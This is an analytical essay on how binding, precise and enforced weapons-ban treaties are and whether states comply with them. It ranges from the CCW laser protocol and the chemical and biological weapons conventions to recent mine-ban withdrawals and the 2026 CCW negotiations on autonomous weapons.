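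When a new weapon causes concern, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can negotiate another protocol without reopening the existing ones. They work by consensus, so any of them can block a text. A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states accept it, and it binds only the states that accept it. A state must accept at least two protocols to join the CCW, but it may choose which ones. Unlike parties to the Montreal Protocol, CCW parties keep the right to refuse any new duty.

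States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, before armies had used such weapons widely, and it entered into force in 1998. It forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone. Natalie Nunn's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (Lieber Institute, 2026) presents the protocol as a model of early and exact drafting because it singled out an unacceptable effect and still let armies use lasers to measure distance and aim.

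That exactness leaves out a good deal, beyond the dazzling and sensor-destroying lasers that the Rome Statute's copy of the rule also excludes:

- The ban depends on what the designers intended, so a rangefinder that happens to blind a soldier does not break it. The protocol expressly exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use, although armies must take feasible precautions against it.
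- It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. A laser designed to blind people who are looking through binoculars falls outside it.
- It does not forbid states to develop, make or keep the weapons.

The phrase "specifically designed" in the laser protocol also puts the burden of proof on the accuser, who has to show what a weapon's designers intended. The evidence for that will usually be in the accused state's files. Under the general purpose criterion, by contrast, a state has to be able to justify the toxic chemicals it holds.

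Similar wording has caused more trouble in the protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. White phosphorus causes severe burns, but armies describe many of the shells that contain it as smoke shells, and governments have argued for decades about whether the protocol covers them. Nunn concludes that drafters should regulate weapons by what they do rather than by category.

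Nunn credits much of the laser ban's success to early and precise drafting. It probably also helped that blinding lasers, like expanding bullets, had low military value, so most armies lost little by giving them up. The CCW's parties had far more trouble with landmines, which many armies already relied on. They tightened the rules in 1996 but could not agree on a total ban, so the governments that wanted one negotiated the Ottawa Convention of 1997 outside the CCW. In Nunn's view, the CCW's consensus rule can limit what regulation achieves. But several European states moved to leave the Ottawa Convention in 2025.

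### Agreeing on what the old words mean

Parties can also change how they read a treaty without amending its text. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning, as well as later practice in applying it that shows the parties agree on a reading. A later agreement does not need ratification, and a statement that all the parties adopt at a conference can be enough.

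This method fixed an omission in the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, but it does not mention using them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned their use in war, subject to the reservations that governments had attached. At the 1996 review conference, Iran proposed an amendment to add the word "use". The conference instead declared that using biological weapons in any circumstances is in effect a violation of Article I. This reading is easy to defend, since a state can hardly use a weapon without first acquiring or retaining it. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026), by the lawyer Barry de Vries, treats it as long settled that the convention covers use.

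Review conferences, normally held every five years, have updated the convention's scope in the same way. They have affirmed that Article I applies to organisms altered or created artificially, including by genetic engineering, which was just beginning in 1972. A ban's scope can also expand gradually, without a formal statement. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans "bacteriological" warfare, and according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the term now also covers viruses, which scientists barely understood in 1925.

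With this method the parties interpret the treaty themselves, so they delegate nothing. Each gives up only the freedom to return to a narrower reading, although a government may find that its diplomats have agreed to something its parliament never considered. The method works only while nearly everyone agrees. The General Assembly's 1969 resolution on tear gas had the support of barely half of the Geneva Protocol's parties, so it could not settle the Protocol's meaning. The 2022 review conference on biological weapons ended without the usual statement on each article. The older understandings remain in place, but the parties added no new ones, and their next chance is the review conference due in 2027.

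Interpretation also has limits. The parties could read a ban on use into the ban on possession because the two are so closely related. To ban research on dangerous organisms or create an inspectorate, they would have needed a new text.

### A precise text or a trusted interpreter

Exact wording becomes outdated because it describes the technology its drafters knew. The 1899 ban on gas "projectiles" did not cover gas released from cylinders. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers refers to "unenhanced vision", which does not include that of a soldier looking through binoculars. But states can apply exact wording with little outside interpretation, as the 1899 rule on expanding bullets showed.

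Broad wording can cover new inventions, but someone has to decide whether it covers a given case. The epibatidine dispute shows how much depends on who decides. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both cover the toxin and use the general purpose criterion, and Russia is a party to both. The five European governments said that Russia had violated both treaties but took their complaint only to the OPCW. De Vries attributes this to the lack of any body to check compliance with the biological treaty. A party that suspects a breach of that treaty can ask for consultations, which are voluntary, or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia argued that only the biological treaty applied. Both sides seem to have understood that the treaties' similar wording would have different consequences.

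The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the problem by using broad wording for its ban and exact wording for its inspections. Its general purpose criterion defines what is forbidden, and its schedules list the chemicals that determine where inspectors look. When the schedules fall behind, as they did with Novichoks, inspectors miss some laboratories, but the unlisted agents are still illegal. The Hague declarations used exact wording for the ban itself, so they did not cover weapons that fell outside that wording.

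Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, recommends a similar combination for autonomous weapons, with a general duty to keep human control over the use of force and specific prohibitions under it. Because the general duty concerns conduct, its drafters would not have to foresee every technology, and it could close loopholes in the specific rules. It would close them reliably only if states accepted someone's judgment about what the duty requires. The Hague Regulations also had a general rule, against causing unnecessary suffering, but in 1915 each army interpreted it in its own favour.

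States sometimes stop trusting a treaty's interpreter. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 and failed to regain it in November 2026, when it received 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). It can still object to a change in the schedules and send the matter to the full conference, but it may be heavily outvoted there too. Other members can reasonably argue that a government accused of using chemical weapons should not help to supervise the ban, but a state that expects to lose every vote has less reason to accept the organisation's readings of a broad text. Kelle had recommended that the parties use their 2023 review conference to reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

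## Do these features make states comply, and what else matters?

Most researchers have tested whether states that joined a treaty behave better than states that stayed out, which is slightly different from testing whether harder law restrains states better than softer law. A state that joins accepts the treaty's binding force, its wording and any court all at once, so these comparisons can suggest that a treaty matters but seldom show which feature matters.

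### Obeying a rule because the enemy does

Most wartime bans have no court to enforce them. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, argues that enemies enforce the rules on each other. A government has reason to obey if it expects to lose more from the enemy's retaliation than it would gain from a breach. Ratification helps because it is public, so each side knows which standard the other has accepted.

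Morrow tested whether ratifying a treaty affected compliance in twentieth-century wars between states. Democracies were more likely to follow a treaty if they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. When both enemies had ratified, each side's conduct depended more closely on the other's. This can protect people or endanger them, because each side may match the other's violations as well as its restraint.

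*Order within Anarchy* (2014), Morrow's later book, finds that compliance also improves when both sides have ratified the treaty, and is worse when individuals can easily break a rule on their own. A gas attack needs stocks, trained crews and orders from above, so a government that wants to prevent one usually can, whereas a single soldier can shoot a prisoner without orders.

The history of gas fits this account fairly well. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol when Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and villages in 1935 and 1936. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany were also parties and both held large stocks of gas, and neither used it against the other on the battlefield.

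Germany's treatment of prisoners is harder to interpret. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton points out that Germany had ratified the treaties on prisoners but treated prisoners very differently on its two fronts. More than half of the captured Soviet soldiers died, compared with fewer than one in twenty British and American prisoners. This difference fits Morrow's theory, because the Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners. But the Nazi leadership also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned to let them starve, and Soviet ratification would probably not have changed that.

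Morrow's result for democracies has a similar weakness. He treats a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to obey, so the treaty may reveal that intention without creating it. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found in 2006 that international law did little to restrain how states treated civilians in war.

This research does give one reason to care about precision. Posner's *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* explains that unclear rules can cause cooperation to break down even when both sides benefit from it. If A believes it is obeying the rule and B believes A has broken it, B's retaliation will look to A like the first breach. The secret American study of 1971 described this danger in the use of tear gas. Posner adds that negotiators find it hard to make rules precise in advance.

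### Whether the Criminal Court saves lives

The Rome Statute rates high on all three features, so it should show what full legalization can do. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945. They counted the civilians whom government forces and 264 rebel groups deliberately killed each year from 1989 to 2011, and compared countries that had ratified the Statute with those that had not.

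Ratification was associated with a large drop in killings by governments. For every 100 deaths the model predicts without ratification, it predicts about 53 with it, holding constant other factors including civil war, regime type and killings by rebels. Governments that had strengthened their own laws against international crimes also killed fewer civilians. Governments in general killed fewer civilians in periods when the Court's prosecutor was more active. One additional investigation, examination or arrest warrant a year, averaged over three years, was associated with a fall of about 43 percent.

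Jo and Simmons distinguish two ways the Court might deter officials, who may fear prison or may fear losing aid, support at home and reputation because of a crime. Their results suggest that the second fear matters a good deal. Among governments that had ratified, those receiving more foreign aid killed fewer civilians, while aid made little difference among those that had not. Growth in the number of human rights groups showed the same pattern. On this evidence, the Court works partly by giving donors and campaigners a clear standard to use against a government.

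The findings on rebels proved less solid. After Michael Broache found duplicate entries in the data, Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction under the same title, which left the results on governments intact. For rebels, the apparent benefit of the Court's own actions shrank from about 17 percent fewer deaths to about 11 percent and became only marginally significant. Ratification, which had no effect in the original estimate, was now linked to roughly 70 percent more killing by rebels, possibly because some governments join when they want the Court to prosecute rebels who are already violent.

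Even the stronger results for governments have weaknesses:

- Government killings are rare in the data. They occurred in about 27 percent of years with a civil war and 3 percent of other years, and the study treats a year without a recorded figure as zero.
- The data on aid end in 2004, and those on human rights groups cover only 1998 to 2007. Statistical estimates fill the gaps.
- The measure of the Court's activity is one worldwide count for each year, so some other global change could explain part of the effect.
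- Governments that were becoming less violent anyway may have been the ones that joined.

Jo and Simmons tried to address the last problem by matching countries that had ratified with similar ones that had not, and found much the same result. They acknowledge that matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

Other scholars remain divided, and Dancy (2024) describes three camps. One holds that international criminal law deters some atrocities, another that it almost certainly deters none, and a third that it may even increase violence. The study of 101 countries is good evidence against the second view, at least for governments that depend on foreign support. It provides little evidence about powerful states that need no aid and have not joined the Court.

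### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman, a legal scholar, led a ten-year review of research on treaties, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to his account for the organisation Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. They then pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

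The review concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective. The review found enforcement to be the only promising design feature that negotiators could change. Treaties that did work seemed to do so more by changing what governments considered normal than through slow legal processes.

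For prohibitions on weapons, the review is little more than a warning, because it pools the effects of treaties on subjects as different as tariffs and torture. Of more than 250,000 treaties, it can include only those that somebody has evaluated. If a disarmament treaty prevented a war, evaluators would have almost nothing to measure.

The success of trade treaties may also depend on retaliation in kind, which weapons treaties cannot copy. If one country raises its tariffs illegally, its partner can raise tariffs on a similar value of goods, and both can return to the agreement later. But a country that responds to a gas attack with gas helps destroy the ban it wanted to enforce. Negotiators who take the review's advice would need other penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of voting rights.

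### States choose the treaties they can keep

In the 1990s, many scholars were encouraged that states kept most of their treaties without punitive enforcement. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that breaches usually came from vague wording, weak administration or changed conditions. They recommended settling disputes, offering technical help and making each state's conduct visible to the others.

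Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose their treaties, so governments may keep their promises because they promise little beyond what they already planned to do. The paper gives the example of two school orchestras that make equally few mistakes, although one has lost most of its rehearsals. This does not show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

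Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two countries to show why deep treaties need enforcement. Without a treaty, each country charges a 100 percent tariff. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other cuts. The injured country can respond by abandoning the treaty for a time.

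In one model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if cheating is punished for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. Even the threat of abandoning the treaty permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general pattern is not limited to tariffs.

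The arms control record partly supports this argument. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it had begun. The second strategic arms agreement, signed in 1979, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Each side could comply while carrying out most of its existing plans.

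Downs and colleagues admit that some later treaties were deep. One abolished a whole class of intermediate-range missiles, and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. They doubt these treaties count for much, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This argument is more convincing for the strategic cuts, agreed in 1991, than for the missile ban, which dates from 1987. But the missile ban was backed by on-site inspections and by each side's ability to rebuild its missiles if the other cheated.

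They also question the Montreal Protocol, the usual example of a successful treaty. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified it, and two economists they cite thought it recorded reductions that polluters were already willing to make. That criticism applies to the 1987 limits, but the parties later tightened them far beyond what industry had planned. The Protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with states outside it. Its later success therefore fits the claim that deep cooperation needs some enforcement.

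The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that states can cheat on a deep and precise treaty that lacks enforcement. It limited the size and guns of warships in tons and inches. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000 tons under a 33,000-ton limit, and the United States justified the excess with a clause that allowed extra weight for defence against aircraft and submarines. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as Japan had announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. The other cases show that exact limits made cheating easier to recognize afterwards but did not prevent it.

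Selection effects weaken much of the evidence that looks best for prohibitions, such as states' good record of obeying the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. Those bans required most armies to give up little, so compliance with them is a poor guide to whether states would obey a ban on something their generals value.

Selection bias does not always run in the same direction, however. Earlier research that Jo and Simmons cite found that countries with a history of civil war and weak institutions were also likely to join the International Criminal Court, perhaps to make their promises of restraint believable. If such a government joins because others doubt its word, and its conduct then improves, selection explains less of the improvement.

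### What the three features leave out

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, criticize the scheme of Abbott and colleagues for treating one formal kind of law as the whole. They argue that law also includes implicit rules around the written ones, and that its influence also comes from legitimacy, custom, how well a rule fits what people already do, and whether those who must obey it helped to make it.

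The Hague Regulations lend this criticism some support, because a score based on the 1907 text would miss that they later became customary international law. The review of 224 studies also lends it some support, because it attributes treaties' effects to norms.

Judith Goldstein and colleagues, who had edited the journal issue on legalization, replied in *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001) that the critics had not produced a coherent broader definition or a research programme to test their many claims.

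Two researchers can largely agree on whether a treaty creates a court, but they would find it much harder to agree on how legitimate the treaty is. They might also be tempted to call a rule legitimate because states obey it, which would make the theory that legitimacy leads to compliance true by definition. But a feature can be easy to measure and still explain little. Binding force, precision and delegated interpretation describe a treaty's design well, but predicting what states will do also requires information from outside the text.

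Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, offers a more practical set of additions. Raustiala separates three things that discussions of "hard" and "soft" law tend to run together:

- **Legal form:** whether the agreement is binding. For Raustiala this is a yes-or-no matter, whereas Abbott and colleagues treat binding force as a scale.
- **Substance:** how much the agreement requires states to change, which is the depth that Downs and colleagues describe.
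- **Structure:** what institutions exist to monitor conduct and respond to breaches.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 shows why it helps to separate a treaty's legal force from how much it requires. It bound the United States and Russia to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The treaty was as legally binding as any other, but it added little, since both presidents had already announced deep reductions, and it created no inspections of its own. International rules on bank capital, by contrast, have no legal force themselves, but they require real changes, and many countries have written them into national law.

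Raustiala leaves precision off the list because, he argues, exact rules are not better in themselves and their significance depends on who reviews compliance. The Washington treaty set exact tonnage limits but did not provide for ship inspections. Abbott and colleagues are closer to Raustiala on this point than the two schemes suggest, since they value precision most where there is no court.

### Inspecting chemical weapons but not biological ones

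The conventions banning biological and chemical weapons are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of verification, the checking of whether states comply. Both are binding, have almost every state as a party, and define the forbidden weapons by their purpose, but they differ sharply in what Raustiala calls structure.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW inspectors check both weapon stocks and the chemical industry. By July 2023, they had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that several states had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. A party that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. States seem never to have used this power, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

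The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, only a small support office and an information exchange that many parties neglect. The Soviet Union, one of its three founding governments, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the matter under the convention but had no right to inspect the plant, and Moscow did not admit the programme until 1992.

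Governments then spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol for biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The concern about cheating had some substance, because a chemical arsenal large enough to affect a war weighs many tonnes and takes years to destroy, while a laboratory can dispose of a dangerous culture within hours and regrow it from a small sample. The lack of inspections therefore partly reflects how hard biological weapons are to inspect for, and treaty design cannot explain all of the difference in results.

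Chemical weapons inspections have limits too. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. The inspectors had little difficulty with the chemicals Syria declared, but they did not stop it from keeping other weapons.

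*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement, which aim to stop the spread of weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban tests. An early inspection system concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Governments responded by giving inspectors much wider access. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

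"Known" matters here because the record would not include violations that nobody has discovered. Baker's evidence still makes verification look like the best-supported addition to the three features. Verification is related to delegation, and the OPCW combines them, but a state can also verify a treaty itself, with satellites or its own inspectors, as Washington and Moscow did for decades. Abbott and colleagues would score those treaties low on delegation, yet they were among the best monitored in history.

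### Leaving the bans on mines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for most weapons that scatter small bombs over an area. Both are binding and precise, and neither allows reservations. Parties to the mine treaty destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and for years no state withdrew from either treaty.

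That changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

| State | Convention | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster Munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

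All five governments gave the Russian threat as their reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly declared that security in their region had fundamentally deteriorated and that their forces needed more freedom to defend NATO's eastern border. They promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war. Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but had to prepare for a more dangerous future. Lithuania had argued in 2024 that it should not give up cluster munitions while Russia was using them in Ukraine.

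Russia never joined either convention, so the treaties did not bind the enemy these states feared. The bans also required much more of some parties than of others. Ireland gave up almost nothing by renouncing mines, whereas Finland has a land border with Russia of more than 1,300 kilometres and had once planned to defend it partly with mines. Raustiala expects states for which a commitment is especially deep to be the least willing to take part. Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia had never joined the cluster munitions convention. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in both treaties, so a border with Russia did not by itself determine whether a state stayed.

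The exit clauses are nearly identical. A departing state must explain its reasons in full and wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop a government from dropping the ban when it was most tempted to use the weapon. But the same clause gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, because a withdrawal begun after the invasion could not take effect during the war.

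Ukraine was already in that position. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the Mine Ban Convention, which does not provide for suspension, and several parties objected. Ukraine could appeal to the general rule on a fundamental change of circumstances, but that argument is weak because the parties promised never to use mines "under any circumstances" and the exit clause shows that they had thought about war. The parties can debate the question at their meetings, but no court has automatic power to decide it.

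Neither more exact wording nor a court would have kept the five states in the treaty, because they left lawfully. But because the treaty was binding, their neighbours and everyone else had six months' public notice of the change, which a government quietly ignoring a political declaration would not have given.

### Weapons that do not yet have a treaty

The estimates in these studies do not transfer to a new weapon. Jo and Simmons report a 47 percent fall in killings by governments in countries with a history of civil war, and nearly everyone already condemned such crimes. No comparable figure exists for a ban on a weapon that armies are eager to acquire.

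Morrow's mechanism should transfer better if both sides have the weapon and can recognize a breach. A side without the weapon has nothing to retaliate with. But if a software update let a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets, the drone might look the same from the ground. An enemy that could not tell whether the rule had been broken would have to guess, and might retaliate against a state that had obeyed it.

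The same difficulty would affect inspections, which have worked best where a breach leaves large objects to find, such as missiles or tanks of nerve agent. Baker draws a more encouraging lesson from the history of nuclear inspections, in which each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. Negotiators who cannot agree on thorough checks at first may therefore do better to accept modest ones they can extend than to wait or to sign a ban with none.

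Timing matters because states choose which bans to join. They are more likely to accept a ban before their armies depend on the weapon, when they have little to give up, as they did with blinding lasers. A ban agreed at that stage may later become deep, without any change in its wording, if the weapon turns out to be useful. The Mine Ban Convention, for example, became a much heavier burden for Finland after 2022.

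## How binding would the proposed rules on autonomous weapons be?

The period when armies could accept a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up much may already be ending. Once activated, these weapons identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those steps. Armies now use them in Ukraine, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but by the end of November 2026 they had not decided whether the rules they were drafting would be legally binding.

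### A text that binds nobody

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the framework treaty that also produced the ban on blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all 128 parties, has led the work since 2017, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The CCW decides by consensus, so one party can block a decision. At the 2021 review conference, many countries wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the opponents, according to *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021).

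In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The CCW's parties responded by telling the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept this mandate. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) attributes the mandate's length to a hope of keeping the subject out of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

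Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired thirty days of formal meetings over the next three years. On the last evening, Friday 4 September 2026, he proposed to "stop the clock", and the experts agreed on their report early on Saturday. The report describes the weapons in question and affirms that complying with the law requires control and human judgment. Russia and the United States insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

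The report belongs near the bottom of the scale of binding force that Abbott and colleagues use. It recommends that the CCW's parties endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal argued that they could be more flexible because they were not making law. Both statements come from a machine-generated United Nations (2026) transcript of the previous day's meeting, which may contain wording errors.

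### "Shall", "should" and "must"

Delegates still argued over individual verbs. A later treaty might copy the text, and lawyers might cite it as evidence of what the law already requires.

On 3 September the chair, In den Bosch, deleted the draft's old paragraph 34, which dealt with manufacture among other matters, because he could not find a verb that suited everyone. Some delegations rejected "shall" because treaties use that word to create duties. The chair thought "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". For example, if the law already forbids an army to use a weapon that it cannot aim at a military target, and 128 states then agree that armies "should" not use one, the duty would start to look like advice. The chair left the paragraph's subject to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not block the text. Armenia was sorry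 that the new draft did not deal with transfers of autonomous weapons.

In another United Nations transcript, a delegate asks whether paragraph 34 was meant to match the duty "never under any circumstances" to use a weapon, which appears in the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. If so, the delegate wanted the same wording. If not, the delegate said, the experts were creating a new standard whose limits nobody had discussed.

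Other paragraphs kept the word "must", which can refer to a duty that exists elsewhere, whereas "shall" usually creates one. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said that "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own duties. The delegate added that accepting the word did not mean accepting these rules as customary law.

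The paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons shows the effect. France is a party to Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 already requires it to conduct such reviews, so for France "must" describes an existing duty. Türkiye is not a party, so on its own reading the sentence requires nothing new of it. The statement works rather like a reservation to a treaty that does not exist yet. It also deprives other governments of useful evidence that the rules have become customary law.

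The United States had a similar concern. Its delegate pointed out that the delegations were parties to different treaties, and wanted the text to state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything else. This demand is reasonable, but it limits the text to confirming duties that states have already accepted.

### Is the existing law enough?

A week after the experts finished, governments met to prepare the CCW's review conference and said what they wanted from it. Most of the statements below come from the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

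Russia argued that the existing law of armed conflict applies fully to weapons that use AI, and saw no "convincing arguments" for further limits. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. It accepted that humans must control them but wanted each state to choose how. It also wanted the experts' group to remain a forum for discussion.

The United States welcomed the report and wanted more work on how existing rules apply to these weapons. It suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. It thought drafting an instrument would almost certainly take several years, with more sessions each year than before. Türkiye went further and opposed any use of the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It preferred a document that records where states agree, and did not want one that could hinder research or oblige anyone to share source code or training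 data.

These governments are right that existing law covers autonomous weapons. An army may not send a drone into a busy town if the drone cannot tell a tank from a school bus, whether a person or a machine selects the targets. But much of that law consists of standards, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, that each army applies to its own attacks. Austria's delegate warned that without new rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Austria therefore wanted the conference to order negotiations on a protocol, and predicted that another round of discussion would settle none of the open questions.

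Brazil agreed, calling a simple extension of the talks "not an acceptable outcome". It wanted a legally binding protocol because, its ambassador Frederico Meyer said in November, technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The ICRC's delegate said the experts' mandate was finished and the only sensible next step was to create the instrument itself. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, neither of which the experts' text bans. Stop Killer Robots wants much the same, but cares more about starting quickly than about the forum, and thought a year of negotiations would be enough.

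China's position was harder to determine. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate that everyone could accept. In November it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian. China risked little by taking that position, since it could expect Russia to object.

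Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but asked what a treaty would achieve if the states that build and operate autonomous weapons stayed outside it.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Two years earlier the Assembly had passed a milder resolution with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against, according to a United Nations summary. The 2026 resolution did not say that the instrument had to be a treaty, which probably helped it attract so many votes, and it could not bind the CCW in any case.

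Two proposals for a binding protocol were circulating by then. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Brazil and five other countries asked for twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed thirty days spread over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

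The review conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, and Russia held up the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Much of the bargaining then took place behind closed doors. The account below comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

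| When | Wording under discussion | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 | A treaty |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | In dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | A treaty, of a kind that nobody could explain |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | Probably a treaty |
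| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Mixed |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Open |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's own full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions". The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than it seems, since in 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. The change from "protocol" to "instrument" was a greater loss for treaty supporters, because a protocol is a treaty and an instrument need not be.

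Under the final mandate, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one.

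More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, by Stop Killer Robots' count. They got much less than they wanted because the conference decided by consensus. A government content with existing law loses nothing when a conference fails, but failure would have left the treaty's supporters without any mandate for the experts, whose previous one had run out. The supporters therefore made most of the concessions. Russia also had some reason to accept a weak text. It has argued that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and a complete failure would have strengthened the case for moving it.

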